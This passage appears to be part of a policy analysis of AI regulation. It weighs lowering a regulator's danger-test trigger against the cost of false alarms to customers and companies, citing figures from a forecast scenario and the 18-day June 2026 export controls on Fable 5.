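Halving the trigger gains more time than any other single change in the table, and a regulator could do it without waiting for better tests, but it would cause more false alarms. If danger were going to level off by itself before becoming critical, the delays would not matter, because the regulator would eventually catch up, but tests would still show only half of the danger. A trigger of 0.25 would therefore cause an unnecessary response only if danger leveled off above 0.5, while a trigger of 0.125 would cause one if it leveled off anywhere above 0.25. If there is a 10% chance that danger levels off between 0.25 and 0.5, the lower trigger adds 10 percentage points to the chance of an unnecessary response.

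Gan's scenario suggests how much customers could lose from such a response. Under a policy that begins with 7.5 months of safety research, they lose 4.1% of the value of AI services over five years. Under a stricter policy, designed for less productive safety research, they lose 13%, including everything they would have received in the first two years. An extra 10% chance of a false alarm would therefore reduce the expected five-year value by 0.4% to 1.3%. In the same scenario, the stricter policy leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed, so the expected loss from the lower trigger looks small to anyone who thinks the scenario's danger is likely to be real.

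Those figures leave out the companies' own losses. Willison (2026) posted an argument that companies recover much of a model's training cost in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so each week of delay is expensive. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) adds that investors may value AI companies less if governments control their releases, and that Chinese rivals might not face the same limits.

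The cost of a false alarm also depends on how quickly officials can cancel it. The June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, based on the America First Policy Institute's dates. If a model earned most of its money in its first four months, an 18-day suspension would take up about 15% of that period.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues for acting early because the downsides of delay often multiply, while those of early intervention often only add up. In the worked forecast, each month of delay raises true danger by 19%. But the argument is weaker if something else keeps a dangerous capability from causing harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that a threshold can be too strict if it ignores the likelihood of harm, since criminals may not have access to the model or society may have strengthened its defenses.

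A lower threshold also helps only if tests understate the danger. If they overstate it twofold, halving the threshold makes the regulator respond 11.6 months before the critical date, when true danger is 13% of the critical level. Better tests would correct the error in either direction. They could also cause some unnecessary responses, since a regulator who sees three-quarters of the danger will respond whenever the danger levels off above 0.33. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* gives another reason to improve perception first. Halting AI development requires a regulator with enormous power, but people can share better information about the danger freely and act on it without a central authority.
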